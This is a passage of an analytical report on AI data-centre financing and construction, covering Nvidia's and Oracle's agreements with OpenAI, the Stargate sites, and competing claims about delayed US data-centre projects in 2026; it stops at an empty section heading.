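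OpenAI closed the funding round later that month. Under the headline terms reported in Yahoo Finance Canada's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*, Nvidia's $30 billion would be worth about 4% of the company. The timing of Nvidia's payment is less clear. In its report for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia (2026) recorded $17.9 billion of net additions to all its stakes in private companies, and it had committed another $27 billion to investments it had not yet made. Nvidia cannot have paid the full $30 billion by then unless it booked part of the OpenAI stake under another heading.

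In the following quarter's report, Nvidia (2026) put the additions for the half-year at $31.0 billion, just enough to cover the OpenAI purchase if almost nothing had gone to other private companies. But Benzinga's *Nvidia's AI Investment Bets Top $40 Billion In 2026* (2026) counted roughly two dozen private funding rounds that Nvidia had joined by May, so Nvidia probably still owed OpenAI some of the money in July.

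### Did the Nvidia deal collapse?

Nvidia's planned investment fell by 70% and is no longer tied to 10 GW of data centres, so "collapsed" is a fair description. But OpenAI also benefited from the change. Under the letter, its first payment would have come in the second half of 2026 at the earliest and might have been only $10 billion. The share purchase gives OpenAI $30 billion without requiring it to deploy anything first.

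In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee some of OpenAI's rent. The developer SB Energy is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will lease nine buildings with 4.25 GW of IT power for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must cover defined parts of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion. In exchange, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 GW more.

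Nvidia will pay under the $105 billion of guarantees only if OpenAI gets into trouble, whereas it would have paid the original $100 billion if OpenAI's expansion went well. The guarantees cover rent on the campus buildings, so adding them to the cost of the campus as investment would count the same buildings twice. The Ohio leases are still much better evidence of future demand for Nvidia's chips than the letter was, because they are signed and name a site. They cover 43% of the 10 GW, and none of that capacity will be running before early 2028, since Nvidia expects the first building to enter service in its fiscal year 2029.

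Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of the fiscal year by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. So OpenAI seems to rent most of the Nvidia chips it uses today from cloud companies, and it was still doing so on a large scale after the letter lapsed. Nvidia does not give a figure, so OpenAI's demand could have been higher or lower than under the original plan.

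The letter's first deadline is a harder test. Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of shipments, which ended on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Epoch AI's rule of thumb is $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, so those sales amount to about 0.8 GW across all of Nvidia's customers. On 20 November Oracle was still some weeks from handing over the Vera Rubin racks at its next large campus for OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have a full gigawatt of these systems by the end of December. An optimist who took the September 2025 announcement as a forecast would have been at least some months too early.

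OpenAI's total infrastructure plans are much larger than its agreement with Nvidia. Yahoo Finance Canada reports that OpenAI had earlier put its commitments to AI infrastructure at more than $1.4 trillion. If all of this went into new data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 37 GW of IT power, nearly 20 times the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. The actual capacity would be lower, because some of the money pays for electricity and the cloud companies' profits. If the $1.4 trillion includes the Nvidia letter, part of it was never legally binding. The total is a poor basis for a forecast unless signed contracts are separated from plans.

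On balance, the demand for chips survived the collapse of the financing plan, though some of it will go to suppliers other than Nvidia. Besides the AMD agreement, OpenAI will use Amazon's Trainium chips as part of the deal in which Amazon invested in it. These chips would count in a scenario that measures American dominance by compute share, but not in one that measures it by Nvidia's sales.

### The Oracle contract

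The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $300 billion for computing capacity over five years from 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *WSJ*. In September 2025 Oracle reported $455 billion in remaining performance obligations (signed business not yet delivered), 359% more than a year earlier. That implies an increase of about $356 billion, which would be hard to explain without a contract of roughly the reported size.

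Oracle's backlog had reached $638 billion by 31 May 2026. More than half of it came from OpenAI, according to The Daily Upside's *Will Wall Street Stomach Oracle’s Costly AI Transformation?*. In September, Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion. Nothing in these totals suggests that OpenAI has withdrawn from the contract.

They also contain very little evidence that OpenAI can pay. Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of Oracle's annual report, notes that no customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue in the year to May 2026. Revenue was $67.4 billion, so Oracle earned less than $6.7 billion from OpenAI that year. OpenAI's purchases from Oracle would have to grow at least ninefold to reach the contract's average of $60 billion a year. A low figure is to be expected, however, because the contract doesn't start until 2027. Oracle expected to deliver only about 12% of its total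 backlog within twelve months.

OpenAI must fund the $60 billion a year from sales or investors. The $110 billion it raised in February would cover less than two years, even if it spent nothing on anything else. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI's finance chief has expressed concern about paying for future computing commitments. A binding contract gives Oracle a legal claim if OpenAI cannot pay, but it does not ensure that OpenAI will have the money.

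Oracle has to pay for the data centres before most of this rent arrives. In the year to May 2026, Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in. At its investor day in October, Oracle (2026) promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal year 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. It raised that sum in November. Oracle also relies on suppliers who let it pay later and customers who pay in advance. Most of the growth in Oracle's backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 came from contracts in which the customer prepaid for the chips or supplied them.

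On 20 November Oracle announced on X that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle posted this one minute after the American stock markets closed and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary, without identifying them. "Fully funded" here means that Oracle can pay to build the capacity. Oracle's target of positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal year 2028 presumably depends on OpenAI being able to rent that capacity for five years, which the funding does not guarantee.

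Oracle's chip deliveries and data centre construction are the best evidence that it is carrying out its contracts. Between the end of May and 10 September it delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to its cloud customers, which Oracle said was almost three times the capacity of the previous quarter. If they were all Nvidia GB200s, they would need about 630 MW of IT power and equal about 760,000 H100e. Oracle did not break the deliveries down by customer, but its data centre in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, is nearly complete.

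The records behind the two agreements support quite different conclusions:

| Record | Example | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release on a letter of intent | Nvidia's "up to $100 billion" | What both companies hoped to do | Payments or construction |
| Accounts of private shareholdings | Nvidia's $31.0 billion of additions | The most it can have paid for such shares | Who received the money |
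| Remaining performance obligations | Oracle's $664 billion | Signed orders | The customers' ability to pay |
| Disclosure of large customers | None at 10% of Oracle's revenue | A limit on OpenAI's purchases so far | Purchases from 2027 onwards |
| Guarantee in a quarterly report | Nvidia's $105 billion for Ohio | Who bears the loss in a default | The cost of the campus |

### How one dollar can appear in three announcements

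Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it, directly or through others, on the supplier's products. For example, a chip maker might buy $1 billion of new shares in an AI company. The AI company uses the money to rent computing capacity from a cloud company, which uses the rent to buy chips from the chip maker.

| Announcement | Headline figure | Who pays whom |
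|---|---|---|
| Investment in the AI company | $1 billion | Chip maker pays AI company |
| Cloud contract | $1 billion | AI company pays cloud company |
| Chip order | $1 billion | Cloud company pays chip maker |

The announced deals total $3 billion, but only $1 billion of chips are sold. The chip maker gets its cash back, less the cost of making the chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, that cost would be $250 million, for which it now owns shares priced at $1 billion. If the AI company fails, the shares may be worth nothing, and the chip maker will have paid for its own sales.

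Circular financing distorts totals of announced investment but not counts of installed chips, which exist however they were financed. It can also make demand look stronger than it is, and a forecast that extends recent growth in chip sales, as many compute projections do, would then be too high.

In practice, not all the money returns to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that almost a third of the cost of a data centre goes on construction, land and utility works. OpenAI's $30 billion from Nvidia equals about 10% of Nvidia's revenue of $294 billion in the nine months to 25 October. Even if all of it had come back as chip orders in that time, it would not account for the other 90%.

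Nvidia also gives substantial support to customers other than OpenAI. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the half-year to July, equal to 24% of its revenue. Some of these companies, such as the glass maker Corning, do not buy its chips. Nvidia has also promised to rent computing capacity from smaller cloud companies that do. It put these promises at $36 billion in July, typically spread over six years, and the amount falls as the cloud companies find other customers. Nvidia records the chip sale immediately and pays for the capacity later only if demand is weak.

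### The Bank of England's warning and the case for the arrangements

In its Financial Stability Report of December 2025, the Bank of England warned about the growing use of debt to pay for AI infrastructure. It considered AI companies' share prices stretched and was concerned that a sharp fall could cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders, because the companies were borrowing more and had close financial ties to one another.

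The two OpenAI agreements create ties of this kind, and public records give only a rough idea of their size. For example, outsiders can work out only an upper limit on what Nvidia has paid for its OpenAI shares, using two quarterly reports. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia could lose on those shares and on its guarantees while also selling fewer chips, and Oracle would have debts to repay on buildings with no tenant. Scott Bickley of the research firm Info-Tech told The Daily Upside that OpenAI was the "Achilles heel" of all the hyperscalers and of Nvidia.

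Nvidia's managers think the arrangements are sound. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang left in November, calls the company's support "disciplined and selective" in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The guarantees take effect only when a partner has completed a building, and the promises to smaller cloud companies fell from $36 billion to $32 billion between July and October. Nvidia had made no payments on its guarantees by November, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). So far, this is weak evidence that the arrangements are sound, because the Ohio guarantees make up $105 billion of the $118 billion total and nobody can call on them until the first building opens.

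The breadth of demand is a better argument. Nvidia (2026) said in August that a single AI lab had been driving the construction boom a year earlier, and that several were now expanding at the same time. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre products Nvidia sold in the latest quarter, and it expects most hyperscalers to secure land and power without its help. Some of those purchases also serve OpenAI, so the customers are less independent of one another than they appear. Oracle would still have about $300 billion of orders without OpenAI, and Bickley thinks its existing revenue could cushion it if funding dried up.

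Nvidia also reported in August that it could not make enough systems to meet demand. While the shortage lasts, if OpenAI defaulted, its undelivered chips would probably go to other buyers, many of them American. The chips already in Texas would stay there and count towards the American share whoever rented them. A default would undermine a projection for 2031 more if it made lenders unwilling to finance the next round of data centres, in the United States or elsewhere.

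## Stargate: $500 billion announced and the sites being built

Most of the data centres that Oracle is filling with chips for OpenAI carry the Stargate name. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank presented Stargate at the White House as a $500 billion project. In February 2026, news reports described it as stalled. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had reached its main target years early, and Epoch AI found work under way at seven American sites. These accounts are all at least partly true, because "Stargate" can mean a joint company, a brand or a group of construction sites.

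### The joint company

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI. The company would begin investing $100 billion immediately. SoftBank would manage the finances and OpenAI the operations, and the other initial shareholders would be Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The partners had not yet finalised their agreements, so the $500 billion pledge was roughly equivalent to a letter of intent.

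A year later the company had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued about their responsibilities. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

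OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed mainly over control of the data centres. OpenAI wanted to own them, since renting from cloud companies can cost more in the long run. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* reports that the two companies agreed terms for a site in Milam County, Texas, only after a very long meeting in Tokyo. SoftBank would own and develop the site, and OpenAI would control its design and take a long lease. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it had signed a 1.2 GW lease with SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which gives OpenAI a stake in the company it leases from.

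The company announced in January 2025 came to almost nothing, as critics say, but construction went ahead because Oracle, SB Energy and other developers could sign leases without it.

### How OpenAI came to be ahead of schedule

The January announcement contains no figure in gigawatts. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described the pledge as $500 billion for 10 GW over four years. By then OpenAI was also calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its contracts with CoreWeave. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes Stargate as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data centre plans.

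The goal became easier to reach. In January 2025 the plan was to invest the money and build. In September OpenAI (2025) wrote of "securing" the 10 GW, and expected to do so by the end of that year. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its target of securing 10 GW by 2029, having added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. By Bloomberg Law's account, this means OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 GW. Amazon, which had no part in the original venture, supplied 2 GW of the recent additions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

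OpenAI therefore missed its own forecast of signing 10 GW by the end of 2025, but reached that total years ahead of the 2029 date. If it had just passed 10 GW in April, it had about 7 GW at the end of January, roughly what it had listed as planned in September and about 3 GW short of the forecast. These figures are for signed capacity. Stargate's construction is not late yet, because the four years end in January 2029. After nearly half of that time, its own sites have about 1.2 GW of facility power running, all of it in Abilene.

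OpenAI's April post does not list the contracts, so outsiders can check only whether the total is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the six largest Stargate sites will have 9.3 GW of facility power, or 6.7 GW of IT power. Adding Amazon's 2 GW brings the sum to 11.3 or 8.7 GW, before any capacity from CoreWeave and others. A total of just over 10 GW is plausible for either facility power or IT power, so this check cannot show which one OpenAI is counting.

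The $500 billion is harder to match to the sites. It comes to $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the six sites, which follow that rule, add up to $255 billion. Power plants on the sites could explain part of the difference. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the data centre tracking firm Cleanview, reports that Crusoe, the developer in Abilene, spends $19.2 billion per gigawatt on buildings and gas plants. Replacing Epoch AI's $12 billion for construction with this figure would raise its estimate to about $45 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI may also be counting rent as investment, since its September 2025 total of over $400 billion probably includes the $300 billion contract with Oracle.

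### The seven sites

In a survey of the American sites published on 17 April 2026, Epoch AI found that the whole project was "more than pure ambition", with enough time left to finish by 2029. The table below updates the survey with Epoch AI's later records of each site. The figures are for IT power, except at Lordstown, where Epoch AI gives only an upper limit on facility power.

| Site | Developer | Running (MW) | Planned (MW) | Expected completion | Last update |
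|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 824 | 824 | Complete, by estimate | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 0 | 1,400 | November 2028 | July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | 0 | 1,750 | End of 2028 | July 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 0 | 857 | End of 2028 | July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 0 | 902 | End of 2028 | July 2026 |
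| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 0 | 988 | End of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | 0 | Under 300 | Unknown | April 2026 |

Excluding Lordstown, 12% of the planned IT power is running. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), the share is 6%, because the later sites will use newer chips. Epoch AI projects 17.8 million H100e for the six sites, of which Abilene has 1.02 million.

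Epoch AI's completion dates already allow for some delay. Vantage promised to hand over its first building in Shackelford County in late 2026, but a Texas building filing gives February 2027. *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which gives an estimated operating date of August 2027. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to the date on a stormwater permit, the end of 2027. *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* adds a year to the date when the local utility will supply full power. *OpenAI Stargate Milam* bases its date on how long similar projects have taken and adds about a year.

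These assumptions are cautious, but they leave OpenAI little room for delay. The four sites expected to be finished at the end of 2028 have two thirds of the planned IT power, and the four years run out three weeks later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* reports that in July, two buildings at Port Washington were roughly half roofed and a third building had half its foundation. Cleanview reports that the state's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the New Mexico site in March 2026, and that environmental groups are trying to slow down the federal permits, which could delay the project by years.

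OpenAI's September 2025 timetable for its Milam and Lordstown sites already looks wrong. OpenAI said then that the sites could grow to 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. In April 2026 Epoch AI could see some cleared land at Lordstown but no large data centre under construction, and the town had banned future data centres. Epoch AI doesn't expect Milam to be complete until 21 months after OpenAI's date.

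OpenAI has meanwhile found sites beyond the seven, including a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the rent. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 MW should start running in 2028 and that construction will continue through 2032. Most of this campus will therefore come too late for the original four years, though some of it could count in a projection for 2031. The 10 GW in the headline refers to the site's new energy infrastructure, not IT power.

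### Abilene's original eight buildings

Crusoe began clearing land in Abilene around the end of May 2024, more than seven months before the White House announcement. Stargate was a new name for an existing project there, so Abilene is weak evidence that the announcement led to new construction.

According to Cleanview, the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction to operation, faster than any other project it has measured. Building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for the next two, but Cleanview says they were still not online in June. Winter weather had also damaged the liquid cooling and shut down several buildings for days. Despite these problems, OpenAI had trained its model GPT-5.5 at the campus by June.

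On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to OpenAI, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that those two started running around 1 November, based on satellite images that showed the eighth building in March 2026 at about the stage the third had reached seven months before opening. A quarter of the 824 MW in the table is therefore inferred.

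In March 2026, all eight buildings were still due to be complete by the middle of the year. Epoch AI estimated that the campus was 50% complete at the end of June, but the figure could have been as low as 25% if the third and fourth buildings were still offline, as Cleanview reported. It reached 75% in September and probably 100% in November. The campus was about four months late, but someone measuring it in June could have reported a much larger failure.

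### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

From mid-2025, OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe discussed enlarging the campus. In September 2025 OpenAI called this a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts". The companies never finalised a lease, and on 6 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the plan. According to The Information, OpenAI had turned it down several weeks earlier.

Accounts differ on the size of the expansion. Bloomberg reported that the campus would have grown from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW. Epoch AI gives 2.1 GW, which implies an expansion of 900 MW rather than 600 MW. The 600 MW figure may refer to IT power and the larger figures to facility power, which is almost 1.5 times IT power at the original campus. At that ratio, 600 MW of IT power would need about 870 MW of facility power, close to the 900 MW of the site that Microsoft took.

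Tom's Hardware soon reported the news less precisely in *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, whose headline refers to a whole data centre although the article is about an expansion. Oracle replied on X that the reports were "false and incorrect" (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026). Oracle said that two buildings were operational and that it had completed the leases for its separate 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. This didn't contradict Bloomberg, because Oracle didn't mention the expansion lease. A Bloomberg reporter then repeated that the expansion lease was off and the 4.5 GW agreement was on track.

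Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's decision to difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of the capacity it needed. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives more weight to a report by The Information that the site would have no power for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling its Vera Rubin chips, and the Blackwell chips planned for Abilene would be a generation behind. This is a good reason not to install Blackwell chips in the expansion, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not have ordered Rubin chips for the same buildings. The late power supply and the financing seem the stronger reasons.

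### What the cancellation changed

OpenAI gave up an option to expand the Abilene site. Sachin Katti, who runs its compute expansion, said that it "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Outsiders cannot trace particular megawatts from Abilene to another campus, but OpenAI's contracted total rose by more than 3 GW in the three months around the cancellation. OpenAI may have to wait longer for the replacement capacity, because power would have reached the Abilene expansion in about March 2027 and Epoch AI expects most of the other Stargate buildings in 2028. Those buildings should provide more computing per megawatt, though. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,240 H100e per megawatt in Abilene and 2,590 in Shackelford County.

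Oracle lost potential business but no signed order. Its other sites for OpenAI, in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Shackelford County, add up to just over 5 GW of planned IT power, enough to cover the 4.5 GW agreement without Abilene. Oracle also avoided spending about $16 billion, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, on servers and networks for 600 MW of IT power. It reportedly already had more than $100 billion of debt at the time.

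Crusoe needed another tenant. Nvidia paid it a $150 million deposit and introduced Meta, reportedly to keep the site from using AMD's chips, but Microsoft took the 900 MW, which is still only planned capacity. If Microsoft builds there, OpenAI's decision won't reduce the American total, because the chips will be in the same Texas town with a different American owner. They may even serve OpenAI, since Microsoft is its largest cloud provider, according to Cleanview.

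The American total does not depend heavily on Stargate. Abilene has about 5% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, passed 1 GW in March 2026, months before Abilene did. If all six large Stargate sites open as planned, their 6.7 GW will be less than 3% of the 255 GW that Europe 2031 projects for the United States. Cancelling all of Stargate would weaken that forecast mainly as a sign that other builders were in trouble too.

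### Epoch AI's corrected estimate

In its April survey, Epoch AI put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power, or four buildings. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matches the IT power of two buildings, or about 0.3 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction the same day, which moved the 0.6 GW from 1 April to late May and the last two buildings from July to November. The original estimate was too high by a factor of two, not the factor of three obtained by comparing 0.6 GW with 200 MW without converting the units.

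Epoch AI estimated the buildings' power capacity correctly but wrongly concluded that the third and fourth were operating. A satellite image from 24 March showed both apparently finished, and the completion date in a regulatory filing had passed. However, fewer cars were parked there than at the first two buildings, which in hindsight was the better clue. Oracle's later figure of 618 MW for six buildings exactly matches Epoch AI's 103 MW per building, but this doesn't independently confirm the satellite method, because the 103 MW figure originally came from Crusoe.

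The correction was quick and public but incomplete. The revised survey gives 0.3 GW but still contains the estimate that four of the eight buildings are operational, so a reader could quote either figure. Epoch AI's forecasts for Abilene have slipped too. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. That requires seven buildings, and Epoch AI now estimates that the seventh opened in November.

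Epoch AI's estimate was only partly independent of OpenAI and Oracle, since it took a post by Oracle to correct it. The post is good evidence here because Oracle was defending its record in Abilene and had every reason to give the highest number it could. Outside estimates of running capacity based on satellite images and permits can easily be a few months early.

### The Guardian's description

In June 2026, OpenAI was using at least two buildings at Abilene, the site it calls its flagship, and waiting for the rest. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had written of "OpenAI pulling out of the Abilene expansion". When The Guardian criticised Europe 2031 that June, it left out the word "expansion" and wrote, falsely, that OpenAI had pulled out of the flagship Stargate project.

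The Guardian's wording is a little more accurate if "project" means the joint company. But that company failed because three partners could not agree on its structure, and OpenAI has since signed leases with the other two.

A more careful criticism would be that OpenAI gave up plans to enlarge its flagship site in Abilene by half or more. This would count against anyone who had already included 2.1 GW for OpenAI there. It hardly weakens Europe 2031, which only describes a German founder seeing bulldozers at work in Texas in February 2025. Crusoe's bulldozers had been there since spring 2024.

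## The claim that half of US data centres due in 2026 were delayed or cancelled

By April 2026, headlines said that developers had delayed or cancelled half of the data centres due to open in the United States that year. The claim had changed in the retelling, as the news from Abilene had. It began as a forecast of delays worldwide, from a firm that had counted only nine cancellations.

### From forecast to headline

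Sightline Climate, a company that sells data on energy projects, published the forecast on 24 February. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Wang wrote that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30–50% of the capacity due that year were delayed. In a March press release, Sightline Climate (2026) said the percentages referred to global capacity.

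The range is lower than one would expect from Sightline's own construction counts. Wang gives typical build times of 12–18 months, so projects that had not started by February would typically not finish by December, making 69% of the capacity late. Wang seems to have relied more on the record for 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped. Sightline may also have suspected that some of the 11 GW was further along than its database showed, which is roughly what its critics later argued.

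Latitude Media (2026) reported Sightline's count of nine cancellations and concluded that delay was the norm. Nine is probably too few, because developers often give up a site without announcing it. On the day the forecast was published, Hiar (2026) reported in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centres would open late, and warned that they "may never be built at all".

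On 1 April, Bloomberg cited Sightline's US figures in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. About 12 GW of data centre capacity was due in 2026, but only a third of it was under construction. Semafor summarised the article as reporting that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled".

Tom's Hardware's headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), presented this forecast as a past event, although the article itself still used the words "projected to be". TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* put "canceled" before "delayed" and gave the planned capacity as 12–16 GW, presenting the American and world totals as a single range. TechSpot (2026) presented all 140 projects as American. Wilkins (2026) wrote in Futurism's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed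 to Open* that developers would probably cancel the unstarted projects. Tech4Gamers' headline, *50% Of The AI Data Centers In The US Are Cancelled*, literally includes data centres that are already running.

Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, explained in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that the firm became Currence in June. On 27 July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* on a Currence outlook that repeated the February figures: 777 projects, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction. A reader could easily mistake the repeated figures for a second firm's confirmation, or for the state of construction in July.

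A separate count existed by then. The Register reported in June that the investment bank Jefferies had found 24 GW due in the United States in 2026, of which 12 GW was under construction. That is also half, but it describes construction status rather than expected delays. Jefferies' total was twice Sightline's, and its figure for capacity under construction was three times Sightline's.

### The rebuttal from SemiAnalysis

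SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, attacked the claim on 18 June. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline missed many real sites and included others that nobody should have expected in 2026. By their satellite count, the top two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. (They compare this with Sightline's 5 GW for the world. Its American figure was about 4 GW, so the comparison is slightly too kind to Sightline.)

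The examples of doubtful projects are persuasive. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. In June 2025 APR Energy proposed a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Cloudburst planned to open only 50 MW of its 1.2 GW Texas campus in 2026, yet some public estimates count the whole 1.2 GW as due that year.

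SemiAnalysis uses software agents to monitor thousands of local, state and utility websites for filings. It checks the filings against satellite images, some of which it commissions for particular sites and days. It takes a project more seriously once the developer has secured at least two of land, power and permits. It leaves improbable projects out of its 2026 forecast, and most early-stage capacity appears in its model in 2028 or later.

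Knuhtsen and colleagues' main evidence is that, over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for the data centres that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation. These small revisions show that the delays had not surprised them, but testing whether the forecast was right would require comparing it with the data centres that opened. Outsiders cannot easily do this because Knuhtsen and colleagues give the revisions as percentages and sell the site-by-site data.

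The article also advertises the SemiAnalysis model. It names technology companies and Wall Street investors as customers, lists delays that the model detected early, and ends at a paywall. It calls the rival forecasts "vibe-coded", meaning that someone had an AI coding tool assemble them from press releases, but gives no evidence that Sightline worked this way. Sightline has a similar interest, since it sells clients a way to tell serious projects from speculative ones, and alarming figures about announcements make that service more attractive.

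The two firms disagree less about the facts than this tone suggests. Both expect that much of the capacity announced for 2026 will not be completed that year. They disagree about whether it should ever have been counted as due in 2026.

### One hundred projects and three failure rates

Suppose that developers have announced 100 data centres of equal size, all due in the same year. The numbers in this example are invented.

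| Status at the start of the year | Projects | Open by the end of the year | Not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction, tenant signed | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Under construction, no tenant | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Construction not started | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| All announcements | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 100 announced projects, 50% fail to open on time. The rate is 20% (12 of 60) for projects under construction and 5% (2 of 40) for those that also have a signed tenant.

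The 50% figure is the right one to use against somebody who adds up press releases. A lender considering a half-built site with a tenant would care more about the 5% figure, but it is a poor guide to the total because the 40 safest projects supply only 38 of the 50 openings. None of the three figures is a cancellation rate. If developers had abandoned 8 projects and postponed the other 42, they would have cancelled 8% of what they announced.

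Sightline and Jefferies both divide by the capacity announced for 2026. SemiAnalysis starts from a smaller set of projects that have passed its tests, and treats the lack of a committed tenant as one sign that a project is at an early stage. Its set is therefore closer to the 60 or the 40 than to the 100.

Even "under construction" has no agreed meaning. Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* cites the property firm CBRE's figure of 5.99 GW under construction at the end of 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) gives 58 GW for November 2026, about twice the level of a year earlier, which implies about 29 GW in late 2025. CBRE's reports concentrate on the rental market in a few main areas, which probably explains most of the fivefold difference.

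### How often announced projects open on time

The closest precedent is 2025. Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late, while Wang gives 26% as a share of capacity. Developers pushed back the dates of another 10% of projects. These figures suggest a completion rate of roughly 65–75%. Wang expected 2026 to be worse because companies had planned the 2025 projects before the sharpest shortages of labour and equipment. But the figures come from the database that SemiAnalysis considers full of speculative projects, and a more complete list might give a higher completion rate.

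Projects planned for later years appear less likely to open. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) puts announced American capacity for 2027–2030 at 300 GW and forecasts that 121 GW of it will open. Its figures imply that about 66% of the capacity announced for 2027–28 will open, but only 26% of the capacity announced for 2029–30. Although these are only the consultancy's forecasts, they are a reason to doubt any projection for 2031 that assumes announced sites will open as planned, as Europe 2031 largely does for Europe.

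Far more projects drop out of the queues for connection to the American grid. S&P Global cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data showing that developers withdrew requests for more than 750 GW of power plants in 2025 and filed new ones for 600 GW. These numbers are a poor guide to data centres due in 2026. They cover power plants, and they do not give a completion rate, because the withdrawn requests could date from many different years.

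The queue in Texas is more relevant, since data centres account for over 87% of it. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of data centre demand there as phantom. However, developers often pursue several sites at once to see which gets permits and power first. If a company wants one site and applies for five, 80% of its requests will fail even if it builds as planned. Queue data are a good reason to discount applications, but applying the same discount to a project with a signed customer and a half-finished building would greatly overstate its risk.

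### Why projects were late

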